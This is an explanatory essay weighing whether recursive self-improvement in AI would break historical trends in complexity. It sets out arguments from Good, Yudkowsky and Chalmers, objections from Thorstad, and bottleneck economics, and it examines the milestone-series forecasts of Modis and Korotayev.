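# Would a self-improving intelligence break the historical trends in complexity?

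## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Over nearly four billion years, life on Earth has gone from single cells to animals with brains, and humans have gone from stone tools to computer chips. Many of the writers who chart this history find that the big steps come closer together over time, and some extend the pattern to predict when the next ones will come. Others object that the pattern comes from natural selection and human brains, neither of which could rebuild itself at will. They argue that an artificial intelligence (AI) able to improve its own design would escape that limit, so a forecast based on the old pattern would miss what comes next. Natural selection needed millions of years to turn an ape's brain into a human one. An AI that found a weakness in its own code might be running a corrected version within days, and that version would be better at finding the next weakness.

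An *optimisation process* is anything that searches among possible designs and keeps the better ones. Natural selection is one, because mutation produces variants of an animal and the variants that reproduce best spread. Human engineering is another, as when an engineer sketches variants of a bridge and keeps the one that stands up. A *constraint* is whatever sets or caps the rate at which such a process can add complexity. Selection, for example, cannot act faster than a species breeds. Engineers think with neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second, and each new engineer needs some twenty years of schooling, whereas a chip runs through billions of cycles a second and software can be copied in minutes. Much of the dispute is about whether removing the constraints on human engineers would speed up progress, or whether something else, such as the time an experiment takes, would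 hold it back just as much.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI improving AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses the term broadly, for everything from people doing almost all the work with some help from AI to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon taper off. In that broad sense, the process has already begun. Researchers used AI to find better training algorithms for neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022, and AI now helps write the code of new AI systems. An *intelligence explosion* is much stronger. It is a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI capability grow at an increasing rate, so evidence that AI helps build AI is not yet evidence of an explosion.

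### What complexity means

The claim is about the growth of complexity, which nobody knows how to measure in general. In The Technium's *The Arc of Complexity*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly says that no existing measure can settle whether a cucumber or a Boeing 747 is more complex. He reports that the physicist Seth Lloyd has counted 42 mathematical definitions of complexity, most of them useful in only one field or impossible to apply to a real object. Part of the trouble is that people want to know different things. *Three Perspectives on Complexity* (2016) repeats Lloyd's observation that researchers may be asking how hard a thing is to describe, how hard it is to create, or how organised it is.

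Description length alone gives absurd answers as a measure of complexity. A salt crystal needs only a few words, because it repeats the same arrangement of sodium and chlorine. A record of a billion coin flips needs a billion digits, because no shorter recipe will reproduce it, yet nobody thinks of it as complex in the way a living cell is. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (Dehghani, 2025) therefore places complexity between perfect order and complete randomness. Gell-Mann and Lloyd reach a similar position with *effective complexity*, the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities, which leaves out its randomness. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 249*, Lloyd applied the idea to the air in a room. Specifying how every molecule moves would take something like 10<sup>30</sup> bits, but the mix of gases, the temperature, the pressure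 and the chemistry would take perhaps a hundred thousand, and only those count toward effective complexity.

The argument needs complexity to mean the amount of information required to describe a system's organised structure. This definition is hard to apply because someone must first decide which details are structure and which are noise, and no program can find the shortest description of every object. Other measures also give different results. For example, *logical depth* counts the computing steps needed to produce an object from a short description, so the first billion digits of pi score high on depth even though a few lines of code can generate them.

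People who study the long-run trend therefore use things they can count as proxies for complexity. Kelly cites the Windows operating system, which grew from four or five million lines of code in 1993 to 50 million in 2006, doubling roughly every four years. Other writers count people, transistors or historical milestones. One of these counts can grow quickly while another stays flat. Kelly also notes that the most complex organisms have become more complex over time, but the average organism has not, since most of life is still bacteria. The claim that complexity accelerates is thus about the most complex things that exist at a given time.

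### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

*Trend extrapolation* means fitting a curve to past data and extending it, and the result depends heavily on which curve is chosen. *Exponential* growth proceeds at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time never changes. *Logistic* growth starts the same way and then levels off towards a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve. In *hyperbolic* growth the percentage rate keeps rising, so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The examples below all start at 1 and take about ten years to double for the first time.

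| Year | Exponential (doubles every 10 years) | Logistic (ceiling of 100) | Hyperbolic (infinite at year 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 20 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 3.9 | infinite |
| 60 | 64 | 39 | – |
| 100 | 1,024 | 91 | – |

The exponential and logistic columns are almost identical for the first twenty years. Real data are noisy, so nobody could tell the two apart at that stage, and a good exponential fit is little evidence about whether a ceiling lies ahead. In the hyperbolic column, the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, and the third two and a half.

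Exponential growth need not be dramatic. CITP, Princeton University's technology-policy centre, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially without ever producing a wealth explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad compares growth curves for machine intelligence. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years if intelligence doubles every two years. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that people who use such models assume the formula will stop matching reality at some point before the critical date, though it could still describe a very large increase up to that point.

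The most famous hyperbola predicted that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues derived it in 1960 by fitting a curve to 24 population estimates covering about two thousand years. They chose the exact day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that the population was then doubling about every 30 years, and that the formula implied a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes a historian who finds the formula's projections fairly accurate through the 1980s and dates its first serious errors to about 1993. A population biologist told Gibbs that the model had not accounted for people choosing to have fewer children.

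A change like this in the process that generates a data series is called a *structural break*. A curve fitted to the data from before the break no longer applies after it. The date in von Foerster's paper had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. That margin reflects how widely the old data scatter around the curve, and doesn't account for a change in what drives the curve. Thorstad takes the episode as a warning to anyone who expects accelerating growth to last. That is fair, since this break was downward, but a structural break can go in either direction.

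### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea that AI might cause an upward break goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

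Good's premises do not justify the word "unquestionably." Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements could become ever smaller or take ever longer, and there would be no explosion. Thorstad points out that Good also treats general intelligence as a single, well-defined quantity that machines can have more or less of. He grants this for the sake of argument, though other critics do not. Good was more cautious about what would follow. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he did not think he was the right person to guess what principles they would use. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but this did not happen.

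### Yudkowsky's three schools

In the decades after Good's paper, people came to mix his idea with others under the name "singularity". The mathematician John von Neumann had already used that word in the 1950s, in a conversation about technology accelerating towards a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the word, remarked in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge saw the arrival of superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity.

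In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, tried to separate these ideas into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The school of *accelerating change*, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, argues that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes, and that this is too little because advances in technology speed up later advances. In its strong form, the school holds that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive.

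Vinge's *event horizon* school starts from the fact that human brains have produced all technology so far. It argues that once something smarter exists, the future will differ in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because to predict what a smarter mind will do, you would have to be as smart as it is. For example, to know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move next, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. This argument seems too strong, because a mediocre player who cannot foresee Deep Blue's moves can still quite safely bet on it to win. Forecasting the general pace of progress is more like predicting the winner than predicting the moves.

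Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the *intelligence explosion* school. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 0.9, one improvement leads to nine more in total and the process dies out, whereas at 1.1 the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred. Progress would then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and Yudkowsky did not expect it to follow a smooth exponential.

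He argued that the core claims of the three schools support one another but that the strong claims conflict. His example was Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer hardware doubles about every two years. Suppose a forecaster extends this curve to 2099 and also expects smarter-than-human AI well before then. Human engineers have produced the doublings so far, but once the AI arrives, cleverer and far faster minds would do this work. A forecaster who still draws the curve at its old slope is denying, perhaps without noticing, that smarter-than-human AI changes the pace of progress.

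A defender of the trend could reply that engineers have had better tools with every generation of chips, including computers that help design the next computers, and the curve still stayed fairly smooth. Perhaps each doubling was harder than the one before, which used up whatever the better tools had gained, and the same could happen when the engineers are machines. This position is coherent, but besides the curve it needs a reason to think that the problems will get harder at about the rate at which the problem-solvers get better. We can't get that reason directly from the historical data, because until very recently all the engineers were human. We therefore need evidence on whether a change in who or what makes the improvements also changes the rate of improvement.

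Three outcomes are in dispute. The old trend may continue, as Kurzweil expects, with AI as the next technology to sustain it. It may flatten into an S-curve, because ideas run out or some other constraint takes over. Thorstad thinks this is likelier than an explosion, and the physicist Theodore Modis reads the timeline of past milestones in much the same way. Or it may break upward, as Good and Yudkowsky argued, into a steeper exponential or a near-hyperbola. These outcomes can overlap, since growth that breaks upward could later level off at a far higher plateau. What counts as a break also depends on which curve is fitted to the past. Growth that breaks an exponential trend might fit a hyperbolic one.

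## The argument step by step, and where it can fail

The argument that a self-improving AI would escape the old trends has four steps:

1. The processes that have built complexity so far all worked under particular limits. Natural selection cannot plan ahead, and human brains cannot rebuild themselves.
2. Those limits set the pace of change in the historical record.
3. An AI that redesigns itself is free of those limits, and it improves the very thing that does the improving.
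4. So the historical record puts no bound on what follows.

This conclusion means only that past trends put no upper bound on how fast complexity can grow, not that it will grow faster. Similarly, if someone has only driven a car in first gear, the speeds they reached don't limit what the car can do in fifth. But tomorrow's drive may still be no faster, because the road may climb or fill with traffic. The argument needs further premises to show that growth will speed up, and most of the disagreement is about those premises.

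Natural selection is the clearest example of limits setting the pace. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers a mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage in reproduction. In a population of 100,000, the mutation needs about 768 generations to spread to everyone. At 25 years per generation, this one small change takes about 19,000 years, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day.

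### The object level and the optimiser

The idea of improving "the very thing that does the improving" comes from a distinction Yudkowsky drew in 2008, during a long online debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He separated what an optimisation process produces, the *object level*, from the optimiser that produces it. Cats, for example, are on the object level of natural selection. The optimiser that produced them is little more than mutation, recombination and reproduction. It is far simpler than a cat's anatomy, and cats don't change how it works. Similarly, engineers have produced an enormous variety of machines using brains with the same basic architecture as those of the first farmers.

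Complexity can accelerate even when the optimiser stays fixed, because its products, such as adaptations or discoveries, make other products possible. Yudkowsky compares this to a search that leaps from island to island. Good islands tend to lie near better ones, so the search does well even though its ability to leap never improves.

Occasionally, a product has changed the optimiser a little. Sexual reproduction, itself a product of evolution, let selection combine useful genes from different parents. Writing and the scientific method changed how people search for ideas. Yudkowsky thinks these changes were shallow compared with redesigning a brain, but he credits them with starting new epochs in which everything went faster. He expects a far larger effect from an AI that can alter every part of its own design.

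*Sustained Strong Recursion*, another of his essays, explains the difference with a bond. A man who spends all he earns buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. He spends the $500 too, but thinks he has learned to invest. After fifty years he has spent $25,000 in interest and still owns $10,000. If he had reinvested the interest at the same 5%, he would own about $115,000. For his wealth to grow faster than exponentially, his rate of return would have to rise as his wealth grew.

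### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

By 2013 Yudkowsky had made this the centre of the argument, calling it *returns on cognitive reinvestment*. An AI can use the results of its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which make it a better thinker. The open problem is how much each round of improvement adds to the next.

He returns to his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1. The first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay, and without them the reaction would have died out. If all the neutrons had emerged without delay and *k* had been the same, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.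 The delay therefore matters as much as the multiplication. An AI that must wait years for a new chip factory before each improvement would progress far more slowly than one that can rewrite its software overnight, even if each improvement is equally large. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this delay the *generation time* and finds that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero.

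If *k* is below 1, Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which each small gain takes exponentially more effort and self-improvement peters out. If *k* is just above 1, he describes a "combustion" that resembles the present world economy. People already put what their intelligence produces back into research and tools, which has led to roughly exponential growth, and AI might simply join that process. If *k* is well above 1 and delays are short, an intelligence explosion follows. He thinks any single self-improving AI is unlikely to stay in the narrow middle range and should either get stuck or break through. This seems too confident. The world economy has stayed in the middle range for many decades, so something, perhaps the rising difficulty of the problems, may hold growth there.

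Yudkowsky illustrates why he expects a break by applying Moore's law to the researchers who drive it. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9, and the one after that 4.5, so computer speed would reach infinity at 36 months. He does not believe that number, and concludes only that researchers who get faster should beat the curve that researchers of constant speed produced. Even this conclusion assumes that every part of the research speeds up with the computers, including the parts that consist of waiting for something.

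### Chalmers's proportionality premise

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives the argument a stricter logical form. His first premise is that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human. He then argues that this AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, which will lead in turn to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step. He adds the condition that nothing gets in the way, such as a war, a ban, or machines with no motivation to create successors.

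The argument depends mostly on its final step, where Chalmers relies on what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent again, and the forty-ninth machine in the line is more than a hundred times as intelligent as humans. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. If a gain of 10% leads to a gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, each machine is still more intelligent than its designer, but the line never gets more than about 21% beyond the human level.

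Even a steady 10% gain per generation is unremarkable if each generation takes a year, because that is slower exponential growth than Moore's law. Chalmers's argument therefore also requires short generations. He argues that they would be short because the machines would run on hardware much faster than brains.

In defence of proportionality, Chalmers points out that a modest difference in design ability can matter a great deal. Alan Turing helped to create the computer, while an average person of the time would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is evidence only about the very start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. He adds that Turing was exceptional at design rather than exceptionally intelligent, and that many more intelligent people could not have done his work. Both objections are good. Chalmers can answer that proportionality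 need only hold until machines are vastly more capable than people. But in the example above that still requires forty-nine successive generations without a decline, and a single comparison from the 1930s or 1940s is weak evidence about the fortieth. Chalmers also argues that small gains in intelligence, together with a large gain in speed, would have some of the same effects.

The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage gains become equal steps. He therefore offers a version that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It requires only some ability that helps produce more of itself, such as programming, and other abilities that increase along with it.

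That last condition matters for a claim about complexity. If AI got ever better at writing AI but not at building other things, the explosion would be confined to AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat this as a real possibility in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They distinguish the "narrow" skills that speed up AI research from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and in their model the narrow skills can improve rapidly without the broad ones keeping up.

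### Three strengths of the conclusion

Past trends are still evidence about a world with self-improving AI, although some people conclude from the argument that they are not. The record reflects the limits of human engineers, but also how hard the problems were, how long experiments took and how much materials cost. An AI would still face much of that. Yudkowsky himself relies on history. He wants a model of the underlying causes that reproduces the old curves when human brains do the work, and then shows what happens when something else does it.

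Good and Yudkowsky reached a different conclusion, that past trends understate the pace to come. This is a definite forecast, and the four steps alone don't support it. It also requires that returns on reinvestment are high and that no other constraint starts to limit the pace.

The most modest of the three conclusions treats a past trend as reliable until some identifiable change and unreliable afterwards. A forecaster could then use Moore's law to estimate computing power up to the arrival of AI that replaces human researchers, but not beyond it. The four steps support this conclusion best, but the change may be hard to date. If AI takes over research one task at a time, there is no single day on which human limits stop mattering. Cunningham and colleagues offer a clearer marker, *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI would keep speeding up progress in AI even with no growth in human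 labour or computing power. Full automation of research does not guarantee this, and they think a surge could begin and later run out.

### The next constraint

Removing one limit speeds up progress only until another limit holds it back. Suppose a laboratory needs 60 days to produce each new version of its AI, with 30 days spent devising and coding changes, 20 training the new model, and 10 testing it. An AI then takes over the devising and coding and does them ten times as fast.

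| Days spent on | At the start | Devising 10 times faster | Devising instant | Devising and training 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devising and coding | 30 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Training | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Testing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 33 | 30 | 15 |
| Overall gain | – | 1.8 times | 2 times | 4 times |

Devising ideas ten times as fast makes the laboratory only 1.8 times as fast overall. Training, which used to take a third of the time, now takes about 60% of it. Speeding up devising further would help little, because even instant ideas would make the laboratory only twice as fast as it was at the start. Thorstad similarly points out that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole can never become more than ten times as fast.

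The remaining stages may also get longer. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on recursive self-improvement, lists the growing effort needed for validation among the things that could slow self-improvement, along with limited computing power and diminishing returns. If the laboratory in the table had to test its cleverer models for 37 days instead of 10, each version would again take 60 days.

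The same effect can occur when each success takes more work than the last, as in an example from Yudkowsky. Every meal needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of work, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, the third three, and so on. A cook with 54 units of work can therefore make nine meals, using 45 units on the hot dogs and 9 on the buns. If a machine then makes the buns without any work from the cook, the 9 units saved are not enough for a tenth hot dog, which takes 10, so the cook still makes nine meals.

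Economists call a task that holds back the rest in this way a *weak link*. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive. He expects weak links to slow any acceleration that AI brings. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), weak links are the main reason the two groups' forecasts differ so widely. The essay's example is the weak-link model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), in which AI raises output by only 4% by 2040.

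The best reply is that an intelligent agent can work around its bottlenecks. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a pile of uranium bricks, which does not push back when physicists insert a neutron-absorbing rod. An AI short of training time could look for a method that needs less training, learn more from each experiment, or favour improvements that pay off quickly. In Yudkowsky's example, an investment that grows a hundredfold in a year is much worse than one that grows by a factor of 1.001 in an hour, provided that the investor can keep reinvesting. Compounded hourly, the smaller gain comes to more than six-thousandfold over the year. He therefore expects an AI to work on its own code long before it builds chip factories, though he accepts that improvements to code will eventually run out.

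Whether this reply succeeds depends on how far thinking can replace the scarce input. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this for computing power. If clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments, intelligence substitutes for computing power and the loop can keep going. Sceptics expect the two to be complements, meaning that more intelligence helps little without more computing power, because researchers must eventually test each idea with a large and expensive experiment. Researchers can't settle this by logic, so they have had to look for the answer in data.

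Yudkowsky argues for rapid progress by imagining minds that run a million times faster than ours and do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He finds it absurd that such minds would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. He is surely right that they would need less. But if thinking takes 12 of those months and building the factory takes 6, the next generation would still take 6 months, which breaks the old trend but is only three times faster.

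### Breaks in the wrong direction

A trend can also break downwards, as world population did. So did Yudkowsky's favourite precedent, the Phillips curve, which linked lower unemployment to higher inflation. Economists had observed this trade-off while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Federal Reserve stopped restraining it to push unemployment down further, employers and workers came to expect inflation, the curve shifted, and in the 1970s the country had high inflation and high unemployment together. In 1976 Robert Lucas generalised the lesson, now known as the *Lucas critique*, that a pattern in the data may not survive a change in the behaviour that produces it. This supports the claim that new optimisers could invalidate old curves, but it gives no reason for optimism about where the new curve will lie, since the outcome in this case was worse than the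 old curve had implied.

Self-improvement could fall short in a similar way. If a chess program's software is fixed, its playing strength rises only linearly as computing power grows exponentially. CITP supposes that designing machines is like this, so that the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. The machine would then keep improving itself for ever without an explosion, because its intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. Yudkowsky replies that software need not stay fixed. He compares Deep Blue with a later chess program that ran on about a fifth of the computing power and was rated some 500 points higher. This supports his reply, but human programmers found those improvements, and the comparison doesn't show how many more there are to find.

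Thorstad doubts that the supply is large enough. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The fish in the shallows are easy to catch and go first, and those that remain are warier and swim deeper. A better angler will catch more fish but will still face this difficulty, because it comes from the pond. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues in *The Singularity is not coming* that science as a whole already behaves like this. Scientists build on earlier results and their numbers grow exponentially, yet he thinks progress is only linear.

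Yudkowsky has a strong reply to those who expect a downward break. Faster or cleverer researchers don't in themselves slow progress. If human engineers kept up a steady pace as the problems got harder, the difficulty would have to start rising much faster just as AI took over, which would be a remarkable coincidence. This reply overlooks how the humans kept up their pace. They added more engineers and more money with every generation of chips. If budgets or populations stop growing, the trend will bend down without any coincidence, and AI will have to make up the shortfall before it can add anything. Still, the slowdown would then come from the end of that growth, not from AI.

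A broader case for a downward bend is that runaway growth always ends. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that because the Earth is still here, no self-reinforcing process in its history has escaped all limits, though it allows that AI could be the first. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise expects that friction will normally turn very fast growth into an S-curve long before any singularity. But an S-curve may flatten at ten times the present level or at a million times. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis argues that once such a curve starts to fall away from the exponential, the growth still to come is only about ten times the growth so far. His estimate assumes that the process behind the curve stays the same. If the argument from self-improvement rules out extending an exponential past the arrival of a self-improving AI, it equally rules out extending an S-curve.

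### The centuries of human design

Natural selection worked without intelligence for billions of years, but people designed steam engines, vaccines and computer chips on purpose. The most recent part of any record of complexity is therefore already the work of intelligence. Self-improving AI would not be the first intelligent process in that record, and extending the record into the future does not mean extending the pace of blind evolution.

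People have also long been improving the means of improvement. Blacksmiths used their hammers to make better hammers. Cunningham and colleagues remark that if recursive self-improvement just means a technology that contributes to its own improvement, the term could cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity.

The argument still holds without the word "unintelligent" if it relies instead on the fact that neither people nor evolution could rebuild themselves at will. Better tools helped human brains but did not replace them, so part of every project still went at the old speed, like the slow stages in the laboratory example.

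This repair weakens the contrast between past and future to a difference of degree. The two differ in how much of the improver can itself be improved, and computers have been raising that share for decades, so recent trends must already include some of the feedback. If the argument is right, progress should speed up as AI does more of the research, well before it does all of it. If progress stayed level while the improvable share rose, that would count against the argument, or at least suggest that rising difficulty was cancelling the gain.

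### Trends that outlive their causes

Some trends have continued even as the technologies behind them changed. Jones notes that US growth rates have stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years, while electricity, cars and computers each transformed the economy. Moore's law, in the broad sense of ever cheaper computing, has held across several kinds of hardware. Each technology may follow its own S-curve, with the next taking over as it flattens, so that the combined trend looks nearly smooth. Self-improving AI might be another such technology.

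Kurzweil gave an answer of this kind in 2001. Yudkowsky had asked him about a chart on which Moore's law kept the same slope until a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain, and Kurzweil replied that such minds were what would keep the law going. This could happen if companies treat the trend as a target. They may then spend less on research when progress is easy and more when it is hard, which would keep the curve smooth. Yudkowsky himself suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to match the pace that the industry expected. But a company that could leap ahead of its rivals would have a strong reason to abandon the target.

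The best answer to Kurzweil is that none of these changes replaced the optimiser. Human engineers designed both the vacuum tubes and the transistors that replaced them, so the smooth curve is weak evidence about what would happen with a different kind of engineer. Despite the steady 2% growth rate, Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. Only much longer records, from genes to brains to culture, include changes in the optimiser.

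Hanson distrusts this kind of reply, because people can always find a reason why their own case is an exception. He favours the *outside view*, which predicts from the record of similar cases and ignores the details of the present one. It works well for everyday plans, such as using the date you finished your Christmas shopping last year to predict when you will finish this year. Yudkowsky answers that this Christmas is very like the last one, but self-improving AI differs more from past cases than those cases differ from each other. He also points out that people who take the outside view cannot agree on which cases are similar. Kurzweil chooses Moore's law, and Hanson chooses earlier accelerations such as the rise of farming and industry. One online sceptic chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, and put the success rate of such beliefs at 0%.

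## Timelines of milestones and what they predict

The records long enough to include changes in the optimiser are *milestone series*, dated lists of major events such as the first cells, the first stone tools, farming, printing and the steam engine. Forecasters fit curves to the shrinking gaps between these events. Using much the same events, some expected milestones to come ever faster in the 2020s, while others expect the pace to start falling about now.

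### From dates to amounts of complexity

Modis published the best-known series in 2002. He collected milestones from a range of sources, including a calendar of cosmic history by the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found that they fell into clusters. He derived 28 "canonical" milestones from these clusters, starting with the Big Bang and ending with a 1995 entry that combines the internet with the sequencing of the human genome.

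To estimate complexity from dates, Modis assumes that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, since an event matters more if it changes more or if nothing supersedes it for a long time. He also assumes that all the milestones on his list are equally important, so the complexity each one adds is proportional to 1 divided by the number of years until the next. The industrial revolution, which he dates to about 1800, came 103 years before modern physics, so it gets 1/103, or about 0.01. The internet came 28 years before AI, so it gets 1/28, or about 0.036. The units are arbitrary, but on this measure the internet added almost four times as much complexity as the industrial revolution.

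In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) applies the method to 14 milestones in human history, from the control of fire 700,000 years ago to AI, which he dates to 2023. AI has no measured value yet because nobody knows when the next milestone will come, so Modis fits a bell-shaped curve to the other thirteen values and extends it by one step. This gives AI a value of 0.0363. Dividing 1 by 0.0363 gives 27.5 years, so he expects the next milestone in 2050. That fit uses the 56 events that came up at least twice in his sources. A fit to all 128 gives 2052.

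After that, the gaps lengthen, and the 56-event fit puts the next milestones in 2085 and 2142. Modis suggests the 2050 milestone could be a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. AI is almost at the peak of the bell curve.

### Two forecasts from one list

Kurzweil drew the opposite conclusion from Modis's 28 milestones, which he reproduced in a 2005 book as evidence for his *law of accelerating returns*. In a reply printed with Modis's 2012 chapter, he states the law narrowly, as the claim that the capacity of information technologies and the amount of computing a dollar buys grow exponentially, and keep doing so when one technology replaces another. He also applies the idea to evolution in general, arguing that each stage provides more powerful means of producing the next.

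In *Appendix L*, a critique of the book, Bess spells out the acceleration. At the pace of the year 2000, all the technological progress of the twentieth century would fit into 20 years. The next equal amount of progress would take 14 years, and the one after that 7. If the time kept halving, infinitely many such amounts would fit in before 2028, and Bess thinks this kind of reasoning soon becomes absurd. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, had already said that he uses "singularity" by analogy with the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside, and does not mean a point of infinity.

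Modis fitted both an exponential and a bell-shaped curve to the values of his 28 milestones and worked out when the next five would arrive.

| Milestone | Exponential fit | Bell-shaped (logistic) fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

On the exponential fit, a new milestone would have arrived every six days by 2022. Five milestones were due by then, but Modis thought none had appeared, and he counted this against Kurzweil in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024).

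Modis dates AI to 2023, fourteen years later than the exponential column's date for the next milestone and ten years earlier than the logistic column's. The logistic curve still did better, because the exponential required four more milestones by 2021. But this result depends on what Modis counts as a milestone. In 2012 he described how an acquaintance had wanted Facebook on the list, and he wondered whether anyone would have heard of it in a thousand years. The last entry on his 2025 list is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media". If he had listed social media separately, at around 2009, the exponential fit's first date would have been right.

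In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) again puts the peak at about the present, though he now describes the method as a heuristic and not a precise measure. The curve has the same parameters as the 2025 fit to the 56 events, so the paper restates the earlier result without retesting it.

### The hyperbola that ends in the late 2020s

Modis's curve grows faster than an ordinary exponential over time, because his horizontal axis counts milestones instead of years. In the exponential fit, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before, and each gap between milestones is about 2.1 times shorter than the last. Infinitely many gaps that shrink like this add up to a finite time, as they did for Yudkowsky's researchers running on ever faster computers. Plotted against calendar years, the same pattern is a hyperbola.

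Andrey Korotayev of HSE University in Moscow made this explicit in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). He reworks the analysis in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025). Instead of the gap between milestones, he plots its inverse, the number of milestones per year, and looks for the end date that gives the best fit. For the version of Modis's list that Kurzweil used, he gets

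milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year).

The hyperbola gives a rate of about one milestone a century in 1829, two hundred years before the end date, one every thousand years in the year 29, and one every billion years two billion years ago. At any point on the curve, the next milestone is due after about half the time remaining until 2029. The hyperbola accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rate, while an ordinary exponential in calendar time accounts for only 28%. Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil called the pattern exponential but printed a graph of a hyperbola a few pages later in the same book.

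He then did the same with a list that the physicist Alexander Panov had compiled in Moscow without knowing of Modis's work. The two lists share no sources and differ a good deal. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, for example, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven. Yet the two formulas are nearly the same, and Panov's list gives an end date of 2027. Korotayev says he had serious doubts about both lists until he saw this agreement. The formula also has the same form as von Foerster's population curve, and almost the same end date.

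Panov himself calculated a different date in *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005). He found that each phase of evolution was about 2.67 times shorter than the one before, and that the series converged on 2004, give or take 15 years. Much the same list therefore gives 2004 or 2027, depending largely on how one fits the curve. Panov warned that his formula was a description, not a theory, and that nobody could use it to make serious predictions about the far future.

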